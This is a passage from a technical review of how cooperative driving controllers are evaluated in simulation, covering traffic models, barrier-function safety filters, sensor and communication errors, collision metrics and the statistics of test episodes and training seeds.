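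highway-env does include a few other kinds of driver. One uses a weighted sum in place of IDM, and it has an aggressive and a defensive variant. For every metre by which it is too close, the aggressive driver brakes 0.5 m/s² harder and the defensive one 2 m/s² harder. But when the highway program creates its traffic, it calls a function that replaces these weights with random values, and both variants inherit the same range. In the published code, a researcher who fills the highway with aggressive drivers therefore gets the same distance-keeping as one who chooses defensive drivers. Anyone who reports results for "aggressive traffic" on this road should print the weights that the cars actually used.

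### A car that brakes without warning

Simulated drivers that follow a formula rarely do anything foolish, so some researchers add a car that does. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) call it a hazard vehicle in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their highway test in the CARLA simulator, three CAVs share a multi-lane road with one ordinary car and the hazard vehicle, which suddenly brakes at 90 to 100 per cent of full force. A harder version, used only for testing, packs five CAVs, four ordinary cars and one hazard vehicle close together. The CAVs exchange data within 100 metres.

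Zhang and colleagues trained three controllers. The full one combines a network that processes the shared data over space and time with a safety filter. One rival has the filter but a plain network, and the other has the full network but no filter. Their collision-free rates correspond to these collision rates:

| Test | No filter | Filter, plain network | Filter, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
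| Highway with hazard vehicle | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten vehicles with hazard vehicle | 100% | 30% | 22% |
| Ten vehicles with hazard vehicle, no communication | 100% | 54% | 52% |

The full controller had no collisions on the highway when the hazard vehicle drove normally. Its collision rate rose to 10 per cent when that vehicle braked hard, and to 22 per cent when the road was also more crowded. Reporting only the normal run would have overstated the controller's safety.

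The filter accounts for most of the difference between the controllers. The evidence that the more elaborate network helps is weaker, because it made no difference on the ordinary highway and the 8-point gap in the harder test may be chance. All the test rates are even percentages, which is consistent with 50 runs each, and the gap would then be only four runs. Communication has a much clearer effect. Without it, a CAV does not know that another CAV intends to change lanes, and the full controller's collision rate rises from 22 to 52 per cent.

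Zhang and colleagues describe the ordinary cars in this test as staying in their lane with the throttle between 30 and 70 per cent, and mention no braking. If a CAV swerves away from the hazard vehicle into the path of one of these cars, the car does not react, whereas an IDM driver would brake at once. Some of the collisions in the harder test might not happen if the other drivers responded to the traffic around them.

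### Traffic replayed from recordings

Researchers can also replay real traffic instead of using formulas. They record the paths of all the cars on a stretch of road, replace one with the test car, and move the others exactly as recorded. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the SMARTS simulator that does this with three public datasets. This version also has a configurable model of radio communication between cars, which is useful for testing cooperation.

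Replayed drivers behave like people because their movements were recorded from real drivers, but they cannot react to the test car. If the test car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind can drive into it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether the surrounding cars react, using four driving systems in reconstructed city scenes. They ran 656 episodes with replayed traffic, then repeated them with cars that follow their recorded path until something blocks them and brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Collisions that were not the test car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Most of the 195 were artefacts of the replay, as 98 per cent were rear-end collisions and only 6 per cent followed hard braking by the test car.

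Collisions that were the test car's fault rose from 113 to 139. According to the paper's abstract, replay under-counts these collisions, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so there may be no difference. The four systems ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, which suggests that replay can rank controllers even when its collision rates are far too high.

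Test outcomes can also depend on which reactive traffic is used. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few IDM cars, the outcome (collision or no collision) changed in 52 per cent of one system's episodes and 45 per cent of another's, compared with 5 to 6 per cent when the test was repeated unchanged. The swap altered both the number of cars and their behaviour, so it cannot show which mattered more.

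Replay is even less suited to cooperative controllers. Each additional CAV that departs from the recording leaves more recorded cars responding to a vehicle that is no longer there. A CAV also can't learn anything about making room for human drivers, because they follow their recorded paths whatever the CAV does.

That limitation has led several groups to build simulated drivers that keep some human habits but can respond to other cars. Alban and colleagues let researchers switch any replayed car to a reactive one, and *Apollo World* reports that reactive cars avoided 87 per cent of the collisions that replay had produced in ordinary scenes and 94 per cent in dangerous ones. Those figures need some care, because cars that always get out of the way would remove the false collisions but also hide bad driving by the controller being tested.

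### Drivers learned from data

A learned driver model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what each car will do next. SMART, one successful type, cuts recorded paths into a vocabulary of short movements and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests a driving system in all three kinds of traffic: replayed cars, IDM cars that keep to the centre of their lane, and cars controlled by a version of SMART. It describes the learned drivers as more human-like than IDM.

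There is some evidence that learned drivers also react better than IDM drivers. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark that replaces IDM drivers with learned ones, IDM cars collided with the test car more often. The paper attributes this to delayed reactions in complex traffic. IDM has no reaction time, but an IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it reacts late to one that is about to enter that lane.

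It is less clear how well learned drivers respond to surprises. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 city scenes in which the test car departs from its recorded path, for example by stopping or turning another way. They selected scenes where the other cars have to respond, and traffic replayed from the recordings hit the test car in 83 per cent of them. They then had six learned models drive the other cars and counted how many of those cars hit the test car through their own fault. For comparison, they also had each model drive every car, including the test car.

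| Driver model | Collisions per scene, test car independent | Collisions per scene, model drives every car |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | not applicable |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.01 |

All six models do better than replay. But the three that look almost perfect when they drive every car cause 11 to 15 times as many collisions when the test car is independent, because they no longer control both sides of an encounter. MTR imitates the recordings much less closely than those three but reacts almost as well, so how closely a model matches recorded traffic is a poor guide to how it will behave around an unfamiliar controller.

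Collisions caused by the other cars set a minimum collision rate for the test, as unavoidable starts do. If the other cars cause 0.14 collisions per scene, even a perfect test car will usually record some. The minimum would be lower in ordinary traffic than in scenes chosen to be difficult, but researchers need to measure it, or at least sort collisions by fault. The benchmark did not include IDM, so it does not show whether learned drivers respond better than the formula does. More frequent decisions by the driver model generally helped.

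These models also learn mostly from city streets, and from traffic without cooperating cars, so their training data has no examples of people responding to three CAVs opening a gap together.

### What a controller does to the other cars

A test car's collision rate doesn't measure the problems it causes for other vehicles. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VehicleArena*, measured these in simulated city traffic. They ran each scene twice, changing only whether SUMO's own driving rule or a language model controlled the test car. In the scenes where several language models shared the road, every model they tested lowered the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destination.

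The deadline explains part of this, because it falls only about 10 seconds after the last arrival in the SUMO run (or the last scheduled event, if later), so a modest delay can make a vehicle miss it. Still, a clean collision record can be misleading. GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions in 112 tasks, but it averaged 11.4 km/h and reached its own destination in only 20 per cent of the tasks with a single language-model driver. In those tasks it also burdened the surrounding traffic more than any other model in the comparison, mainly through delays and missed trips.

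Highway researchers could use the same method without a language model. They could run each random start twice, once with an IDM driver in place of the test car and once with the controller, and compare the speeds and collisions of all the other cars. highway-env's standard reward misses these effects. For example, it does not change if the test car brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide.

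## Controllers with a built-in safety guarantee

Some papers on cooperative driving report no collisions. Most of them use a safety filter that can override the learned controller, and the filter may matter more than the controller, as it did in the hazard-vehicle test of Zhang, Han and colleagues. To interpret a collision rate of zero, a reader needs to know how the filter works and when its safety proof holds.

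### One step of a control barrier function

Many of these filters use a control barrier function. This is a safety margin $h$, calculated from the cars' positions and speeds, which is zero or more whenever the car is safe. At every step $k$ the filter allows only actions for which

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_k$$

where $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one step. With $\eta = 0.1$, a margin of 10 metres can shrink to 9 metres, then to 8.1, and so on, but it never becomes negative.

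Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s, 28 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s, and chooses a new acceleration $a$ every 0.1 seconds. Its engineers define the margin $h$ as the gap minus the distance their car covers in one second, so $h$ is 28 − 25 = 3 metres, and they set $\eta$ to 0.1.

1. After the next step the margin must be at least 2.7 metres.
2. The gap will shrink by 0.5 metres to 27.5, whatever the car does now, because in the simulator's equations an acceleration changes the speed first and the position only one step later.
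3. The speed will be $25 + 0.1a$, so the margin will be $2.5 - 0.1a$.
4. That is at least 2.7 only if $a \le -2$. The car has to brake at 2 m/s² or harder.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed acceleration closest to the proposed one, $a_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_a \,(a - a_{\text{prop}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2.5 - 0.1a \ge 2.7, \quad -6 \le a \le 3$$

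If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 2 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. On a real road layout, the problem also includes steering and has one condition for each neighbouring car.

Sometimes the problem has no solution. If the following car is travelling at 30 m/s, 32 metres behind the same car, the margin is 2 metres, and the same calculation requires braking at 8 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² available. The guarantee no longer holds, although the car is not yet in danger. Braking at 6 m/s² would bring it only about 8 metres closer to the car ahead before their speeds matched.

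Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a more dangerous case, in which the margin leaves out the braking distance. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a stationary car and may shrink by at most a fifth per step. At 14 m/s (50 km/h) a car covers 1.4 metres per step, a fifth of 7 metres, so the condition requires no braking until 7 metres remain. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop. It would hit the obstacle at more than 10 m/s, even though it had satisfied the condition at every step until 7 metres remained. A limit of 4 per cent per step would prevent this crash, but the car would have to start slowing down 35 metres away, and the condition would fail again at twice the speed.

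### Han and Miao's filter for lane changes

*Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) adds such a filter to a learned lane-changing policy. Each car learns on its own but receives the average speed of nearby connected cars in each lane. Twice a second, the policy proposes to keep the lane, move left or move right. The filter runs 100 times a second and looks for steering and acceleration that would carry out the proposal and satisfy the barrier condition. If it finds none, it tests the other manoeuvres, starting with the one the policy ranks highest. If none passes, the car makes an emergency stop.

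Han and Miao prove that a car that starts safe stays safe, assuming the optimisation has a solution in every safe state. The proof is two lines long and applies the barrier condition repeatedly. The hard part is showing that the assumption is true, which they do not do for their cars. The emergency stop happens only when the assumption has failed, so the proof does not cover it, and a car that stops dead in a highway lane may cause a crash behind it.

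They also prove a weaker version, in which the filter may miss the condition by up to $Z$ at each step, so the margin can fall to $-Z/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a permitted shortfall of 10 centimetres per step, the margin can fall to one metre below zero, so engineers would have to add a metre to the margin beforehand.

The test road is a 1,000-unit loop with 100 to 900 cars. Han and Miao ran the simulation from 30 random starts at each density. The filter changed 4,416 actions per episode with 100 cars and 242,976 with 900. If every car made 2,000 decisions in an episode, the filter changed about 2 and 13 per cent of them. Han and Miao present these counts as collisions avoided. This overstates the effect, because a filter also changes actions that would have used up the safety margin too quickly without causing a collision.

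In their runs without the filter, every episode ended in a crash within the first few decisions. Even after 2,000 training episodes, a lucky run at the lowest density lasted 18 decisions, while runs with the filter lasted the full 2,000 decisions. The policy had learned which lane to prefer but hardly anything about avoiding other cars, and a collision rate for the complete system would not have shown this.

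### Looking ahead until every car has stopped

Xu and colleagues remove Han and Miao's proviso by changing the margin. For each possible action, their filter predicts what would happen if the car took that action for one step and then all the cars braked as hard as they could, each steering along its own route, until they stopped. The smallest margin in this prediction, $B$, replaces $h$ in the barrier condition.

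The optimisation then always has a solution. If all the cars can stop safely by braking fully, $B$ is zero or more. If they start braking now, they follow the predicted stop, and the smallest margin over the rest of it cannot be lower. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition. In the example of the stationary car, with the maximum shrinkage of one half per step that Xu and colleagues chose, this filter would start to slow the car at about 19 metres, and the car could still stop in time.

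Each car calculates its own action. Ten times a second, all the cars broadcast their state and route, and each pair divides up how much the margin between them may shrink, with the car approaching the other getting the larger share. The calculation takes about 13 of the 100 milliseconds available.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany. Neither is a highway, but both require cars to merge and compete for gaps. The researchers deliberately left ten policies half-trained so that the cars would crash often, then ran each filter in 60 one-minute simulations with 12 or 16 cars. The collision counts include contact with the edge of the lane, and a crash between two cars counts twice.

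| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed, of 60 | Switches to full braking per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | n/a |
| One step ahead, exact car shapes | 0.61 | 60 | not reported |
| One step ahead, best of five versions | 0.25 | 60 | not reported |
| Braking predicted over a fixed time | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Full braking in place of any unsafe action | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
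| Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution. The fixed-time filter had no collisions, but in 14 runs the cars reached a state from which the planned braking would no longer have been safe, so collision counts alone can miss unsafe states.

The largest test used recordings of 1,264 cars and vans at the same roundabout. These vehicles drove 115 kilometres in total, or about 91 metres each. The cars under test had no collisions, and their median travel time was 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers.

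Xu and colleagues replaced every recorded vehicle with a controlled one, so the simulation had no human drivers and the recordings supplied only the arrival times, starting states, routes and vehicle sizes. They also left out all periods with pedestrians or cyclists. The result shows that connected cars can handle a realistic pattern of arrivals together, but not how they would interact with human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists.

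The time savings make this limitation more important. The human drivers usually let a circulating car pass unless it was at least 3.9 seconds away, while the controlled cars tended to enter if it was more than 1.4 seconds away. The filter does not account for right of way. In one scene a circulating car had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s because another car entered in front of it. It could brake at once because it was connected and ran the same filter. A human driver who took a second to react would have travelled almost 9 metres before braking. The controlled cars also gave a rougher ride, with typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times that of the human drivers.

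### What the proof assumes

Xu and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The cars move exactly as the simulator's equations predict. The proof covers only the moments at which the program updates the cars, ten times a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between updates. It also relies on the braking limit. If a wet road allowed 4 m/s² instead of 6, a car at that speed would need 24 metres to stop instead of 16.
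- Each run starts in a state from which the cars can still avoid a collision, and cars that arrive later do not spoil this. The test program placed cars only where this was true. Many random highway starts do not meet the condition, since some of them already make a crash unavoidable.
- All the cars cooperate and share their states, routes and dimensions by radio, without delay or loss.

In the simulator, all three assumptions are true because the researchers programmed them in. The filter predicts the cars' movements with the same equations that the simulator then uses to move them. A collision would contradict the theorem, so it would point to a programming error or to an assumption that the test had broken by accident. A run without collisions confirms that the program does what the proof describes. This is worth checking, since filters are easy to get wrong, but it is mostly a test of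 the implementation. Running it ten times as often would add very little to what anyone knows about real roads, where the assumptions fail at some unknown rate. (Even in a test that could fail, a count of zero only sets an upper limit on the collision rate.)

Runs with a filter measure what the proof does not cover, such as speed, comfort and how often the filter steps in. How often it steps in also gives some information about the learned policy. In Xu and Alrifaee (2026), *Beyond Safety Filtering*, the cars at a simulated intersection carried out the policy's own actions while the program calculated how much a filter would have corrected them. The correction was 1.3 per cent for the best policy trained with the barrier condition as part of its reward, 1.9 per cent for the best one trained with a penalty for short times to collision, and 10.0 per cent for the best one trained with a penalty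 for short distances.

Another useful check is to switch the filter off after training. Xu and colleagues did this with their half-trained policies, which had 0.89 collisions per kilometre without a filter. After further training with the filter on and a penalty for each correction, the unfiltered rate fell to 0.04. Reporting collision rates both with and without the filter would take highway studies almost no extra work.

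### Wrong positions and speeds

The filter's calculation depends on accurate data. In the worked example, the car had to brake at 2 m/s². If the data overstated the gap to the leader by 3 metres and the leader's speed by 3 m/s, the margin would appear to be 6 metres instead of 3, and the filter would let the car accelerate at its maximum of 3 m/s².

Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) tested errors of this size in the CARLA simulator in *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*. Each car knew its own state exactly, but they added random errors, drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, to the positions and speeds it observed for all other vehicles. They also tried larger errors of about 4 to 5 that kept the same sign, either for all vehicles during part of the run or for selected vehicles throughout it. Lasting errors are harder to handle because a filter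 that runs many times a second can soon correct a mistake caused by random noise.

Their own controller uses a robust barrier condition. It requires the margin to hold for every true state that is consistent with the measurement, up to a maximum error that the engineers choose. Three CAVs shared the highway with three simulated human drivers, one of which braked suddenly. These are the collision rates over 50 episodes for each combination:

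| Controller | No errors | Random errors | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70% | 68% | 76% |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0% | 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Robust barrier filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robust filter also had no collisions at an intersection, where the ordinary filter crashed in up to 6 per cent of episodes. On the highway, the two filters differed by one or two crashes in 50 runs, which could easily be chance. The comparison with the unfiltered policy is much clearer, but that policy crashed about as often without errors as with them, so the errors did not make it unsafe.

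This test breaks the ordinary filter's assumptions. It does not break the robust filter's assumptions if the maximum error is at least as large as the errors in the test, and the zeros then again mainly confirm that the filter was implemented correctly. Errors above the maximum would be a harder test. Engineers can't just choose a very large maximum, because that makes the filter too cautious. In the worked example, a robust filter with a maximum error of 3 would have to allow for a leader 3 metres closer and 3 m/s slower than measured, even if the data were perfectly correct. It would require braking at 8 m/s², which the car cannot do, so the optimisation would have no solution.

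### Faulty observations without a filter

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, studied much larger errors in a merging test they built from highway-env. Four CAVs, some on a one-lane main road and some on a ramp, have to pass the merging point. In each fault, one car receives a wrong position and speed for one of its neighbours. The position was wrong by 9.1 metres on average when the errors came from a second neural network trained to choose the most damaging ones.

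There is no safety filter in this test. The fault-tolerant policy instead has a memory of past observations, from which it estimates whether a neighbour's data are faulty and where that neighbour really is. It recognised 96 per cent of the faults and cut the average position error to 3.4 metres. Shi and colleagues trained each method with six seeds and took the best policy of each for their widest comparison, which gave these collision rates:

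| Errors during the test | Fault-tolerant policy | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Random | 10.4% | 19.6% |
| Chosen by a network trained against this policy | 10.1% | 21.6% |

In tests by Shi and colleagues, the best fault-tolerant policy crashed four times as often with random errors as without them. Choosing the best of six seeds also makes the results in both columns of the table look better. They conclude that their method comes close to the performance of a system without faults, which is true in another of their comparisons, where it crashed in 12.5 per cent of episodes with faults and an ordinary policy crashed in 11.3 per cent without them.

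The hostile network was trained to lower the cars' total reward, which it could do by making them brake for no reason, so it did not represent the worst case for safety. Against one ordinary policy, it produced fewer collisions than random errors did (18.4 per cent compared with 21.2), but the cars took longer to merge. Training such a network on collisions alone would be a better way to find the most dangerous errors.

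### Late and lost messages

Cars receive slightly old data even over a perfect radio link. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025), which applies barrier functions to merging, uses the standard safety message that cars broadcast ten times a second. Just before each new message arrives, the data are a tenth of a second old, and a car at 30 m/s has moved 3 metres.

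Delay makes only some manoeuvres more dangerous. If a car uses old positions without correcting them, the car ahead appears closer than it is, which makes the filter more cautious. But a car coming up from behind in the next lane appears further back than it is. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a speed of 30 m/s, the gap behind a car about to change lanes is 6 metres shorter than the car calculates. One-lane tests miss much of the danger from delay because they include no lane changes.

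*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) tests several controllers with delays on a simulated highway in CARLA, including the one that had no collisions under state errors in 2023. Delay is measured in time steps. A step lasts 100 milliseconds on the team's test vehicles, so two steps would be 200 milliseconds, the upper end of the 50 to 200 milliseconds the paper gives for production networks.

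| Controller | Delay | Collisions in 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-aware training, no filter | 2 steps | 42 |
| The 2023 controller with its robust filter | 2 steps | 15 |
| Training with random noise in the observations | 2 steps | 10 |
| Delay-aware training and a filter | 2 steps | 2 |
| Delay-aware training and a filter | varies from 0 to 5 steps | 0 |

The 2023 controller went from no collisions to 15 when the researchers broke one of its assumptions in a way its designers had not planned for. Training with delays and widening the filter's margins cut the collisions to two. Smith and colleagues describe their filter as a formal guarantee, so at least one condition of that guarantee did not hold in those two crashes. Like Han and Miao's car, theirs makes an emergency stop when no safe action exists.

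Lost messages did less harm in Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *SIGN-MAPPO*, which simulated an intersection without traffic lights in SUMO, with 90 vehicles, half of them CAVs. A learned policy chooses between stopping and going, and a set of rules, rather than a barrier function, resolves conflicts before a car enters. About 0.1 per cent of vehicles were involved in a collision, or roughly four of the 4,050 in 45 episodes. Delaying the cars' position data by 30 to 180 milliseconds or dropping 10 to 50 per cent of it hardly changed the collision rate, but vehicles took longer to cross.

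The intersection makes this easier because a car without fresh data can wait at the stop line, which a car at highway speed cannot do. Random message loss is also mild. If a car is sent ten messages a second and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being lost, a given half-second passes without any message only about one time in 32. Real radio losses often come in bursts, for example when a truck blocks the signal. Completely losing the messages that tell other cars whether a car intends to stop or go had a much larger effect, raising the share of vehicles in collisions from 0.10 to 1.22 per cent.

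There is less evidence for one-lane platoons. *DCT-MARL* (2025) trains a platoon to cope with changing delays and lost messages, but its main results are about string stability and comfort.

Engineers can also account for radio delay and message loss in the proof. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) does this for cooperative cruise control, and shows how a longer radio delay affects the distance that cars must keep. Its guarantee covers only collisions that would be the car's own fault. Another car can still hit it from behind, cut in without giving way or drive towards it on the wrong side of the road. A simulated test counts all of these as collisions, so a controller that meets this guarantee can still have a collision rate above zero.

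## Scoring and repeating the runs

A collision rate depends on how researchers count collisions as well as on how the cars drive. Suppose four CAVs drive together in each of ten episodes, and in one episode two of them hit each other. The collision rate is 10 per cent if researchers count episodes, but 5 per cent (2 in 40) if they count cars. If each car drove one kilometre per episode, the rate can also be given as one collision in 40 vehicle-kilometres.

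### The measures

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) presents a MARL method in which CAVs send each other the actions they expect to choose next. The paper tests the method on a modified version of highway-env and scores the results by episode. The collision rate includes only collisions that involve a CAV, not crashes between two simulated human drivers. The arrival rate is the share of episodes in which every CAV reaches its destination.

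Both measures count an episode as failed if any one car fails, so adding cars makes the result look worse. If each car had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, 3.9 per cent of episodes with four cars would fail, and 9.6 per cent of episodes with ten. When Parada and colleagues varied the number of CAVs at an intersection, the collision rate rose from 0 with two cars to 5.2 per cent with ten. If each crash involved two cars, only about 1 per cent of the cars in the ten-car episodes crashed.

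| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | share of episodes with at least one collision | distance driven, force of the impact |
| Collisions per kilometre | collisions divided by distance driven | force of the impact |
| Arrival rate | share of episodes in which every CAV reaches its destination | near misses |
| Mean speed | distance divided by driving time | whether the drive ended in a crash |
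| Time to collision | gap divided by closing speed | very close following at equal speeds |
| Mean reward | total score per episode, averaged over episodes | which part of the score earned it |

Papers score runs differently. *DriveMind* (2025) has one measure for reaching the goal and another, the success rate, for reaching it without a collision. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) also records the speed at impact, which distinguishes a touch at 1 m/s from a crash at 20 m/s.

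Time to collision has no finite value while the car ahead is pulling away, so its average over a whole run means little. The smallest value in each episode, or the share of driving time below a threshold, is more useful. Either measure gives some information from every episode, whereas a collision count doesn't show how close a collision-free run came to a crash.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports separate collision-free rates for the episodes during and after training. The training rate includes crashes that happened while the policy was still learning. It measures how dangerous the learning was, which would matter if a real car had to learn this way, but it does not estimate how safe the finished controller is.

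### Winning on reward, or by hardly driving

The default reward in highway-env can favour a car that crashes, and a heavier penalty does not necessarily cure this. On the highway, Parada and colleagues keep the weight of 0.4 for speed but make the collision penalty five times as large, at −5, and an episode lasts up to 40 steps. Assume that the speed term runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, as in highway-env's default, and that a crash ends the episode, on average halfway through. Three invented controllers would then score as follows:

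| Controller | Collision rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30 m/s | 10% | 14.7 |
| Always 25 m/s | 2% | 7.8 |
| Always 20 m/s | 0% | 0 |

The fastest car earns 16 points in an episode without a crash and 3 in one that ends in a crash. It crashes five times as often as the car at 25 m/s but scores almost twice as much. Even if it crashed in half of its episodes, it would still average 9.5 points, compared with 7.8 for the slower car.

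Parada and colleagues chose these weights by a search that put safety first, so they considered more than the total. Their lane-merging test uses a collision weight of only −1, which a car at top speed offsets in two and a half steps. They report that the rival methods in that test often sacrificed safety for speed.

The car that always drives at 20 m/s avoids every collision for a different reason. In highway-env's default start, it begins behind slightly faster traffic, so it drops back and never reaches another car as long as the others keep their speed.

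Trained policies may also appear safer because they drive less. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained a simulated car in MetaDrive with an extra reward from a model that scores pictures of the road. They called an episode catastrophic if its safety cost exceeded four times the permitted budget. On their hardest setting, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6 per cent with the old method to 19.4 per cent with the new one. But the new method incurred no cost and earned almost no reward in 28.6 per cent of its episodes, compared with 5.2 per cent for the old one, and Tetteh and Fleming accept that some of the gain may come from less active cars. In their separate racing test, no policy completed the route, and lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled.

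Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) explain in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a strong incentive to avoid risk can produce a policy that never reaches its goal. In their tests on simulated robots, some rival methods earned more reward by breaking the safety limit. Yet their own cooperative driving test compares methods by collective reward. A collision rate should always appear with the arrival rate or the distance driven, and any reward should appear with the collision rate and one of those measures.

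### How much a number of episodes can prove

Suppose a trained controller completes 97 of 100 test episodes. Its true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The simplest 95 per cent interval is 97 ± 3.3, but that runs past 100 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $\hat p$ for the measured rate, $n$ for the number of episodes and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

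If a controller succeeds in 97 of 100 episodes, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true success rate is about 91.5 to 99.0 per cent. It may therefore fail in anywhere from about one episode in 100 to one in 12.

A record without any collision also has an upper limit. If the true collision rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

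$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean episodes, the collision rate may still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 50 it may be almost 6 per cent. Getting the limit below 1 per cent takes 300 clean episodes. (The limit applies to episodes like those in the test. Turning it into a rate per kilometre of real road takes further steps.) *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives 0 to 7.1 per cent for no successes in 50, which is the Wilson interval. It is a little wider because it guards against errors in both directions.

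Comparing two controllers takes more episodes still. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, at the 5 per cent significance level. For collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each controller then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Collision rates to tell apart | Episodes per controller |
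|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 2% and 5% | about 590 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With only 100 episodes per controller, a study would detect the difference between crash rates of 2 and 5 per cent about one time in five. Better controllers are harder to compare because they crash less often, so each episode gives less information.

Even a large test can fail to show which version of a planner is safer. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on a planner for self-driving cars, compares versions of the planner on 15,357 checks each. One version's planned paths ended in 18 collisions, 38 per cent fewer than another's 29. If the two were equally safe, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven, and the paper does not treat it as established.

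### New test episodes and new training runs

All of these intervals apply to one trained controller. A paper that proposes a training method makes a wider claim, that the method tends to produce good controllers, which can be tested only by repeating the training. Neural network training starts from random values and involves random choices throughout, so the same method produces a different controller with a new seed.

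*RE-0* (2026) studies AI agents that write control code for robots. On one task, the agent succeeded in 34 of 50 tests before training. The first training run produced an agent that succeeded in all 50, but two more runs with the same data and recipe each produced an agent that succeeded in 33. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 is 92.9 to 100 per cent. That interval is correct for the first agent, but it would have been a badly wrong forecast for the next, which succeeded in 66 per cent of its tests.

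The arithmetic explains why more test episodes cannot repair this. Let $k$ be the number of training seeds, $m$ the number of test episodes for each resulting controller, $p$ the average collision rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true rates between controllers. The variance of the measured average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{k\,m}$$

Running more test episodes per training seed reduces only the second term, the error from testing each seed on a limited number of episodes. Suppose the average rate is 20 per cent and $\sigma$, the standard deviation between seeds, is 8 percentage points. With two seeds, the standard error is about 5.7 points whether each is tested for 1,000 episodes or a million. Ten seeds with 100 episodes each reduce it to 2.8 points, with half as many test episodes as two seeds with 1,000 each.

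In practice two seeds are even worse, because researchers also have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same two numbers. The standard 95 per cent interval, which allows for this, is the mean plus or minus 9.0 sample standard deviations for two seeds, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. Zhou and colleagues' two seeds on the two-lane highway are therefore almost no evidence of which training method is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". It also gives a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, which for three seeds is less than half as wide as it should be.

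*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how the interval around the mean score changes with the number of seeds, by training eight methods with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. The interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so a small error bar from three seeds can be due to luck.

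The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to training runs. If all three runs produce a safe controller, up to 63 per cent of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. If all ten runs produce a safe controller, the limit falls to 26 per cent.

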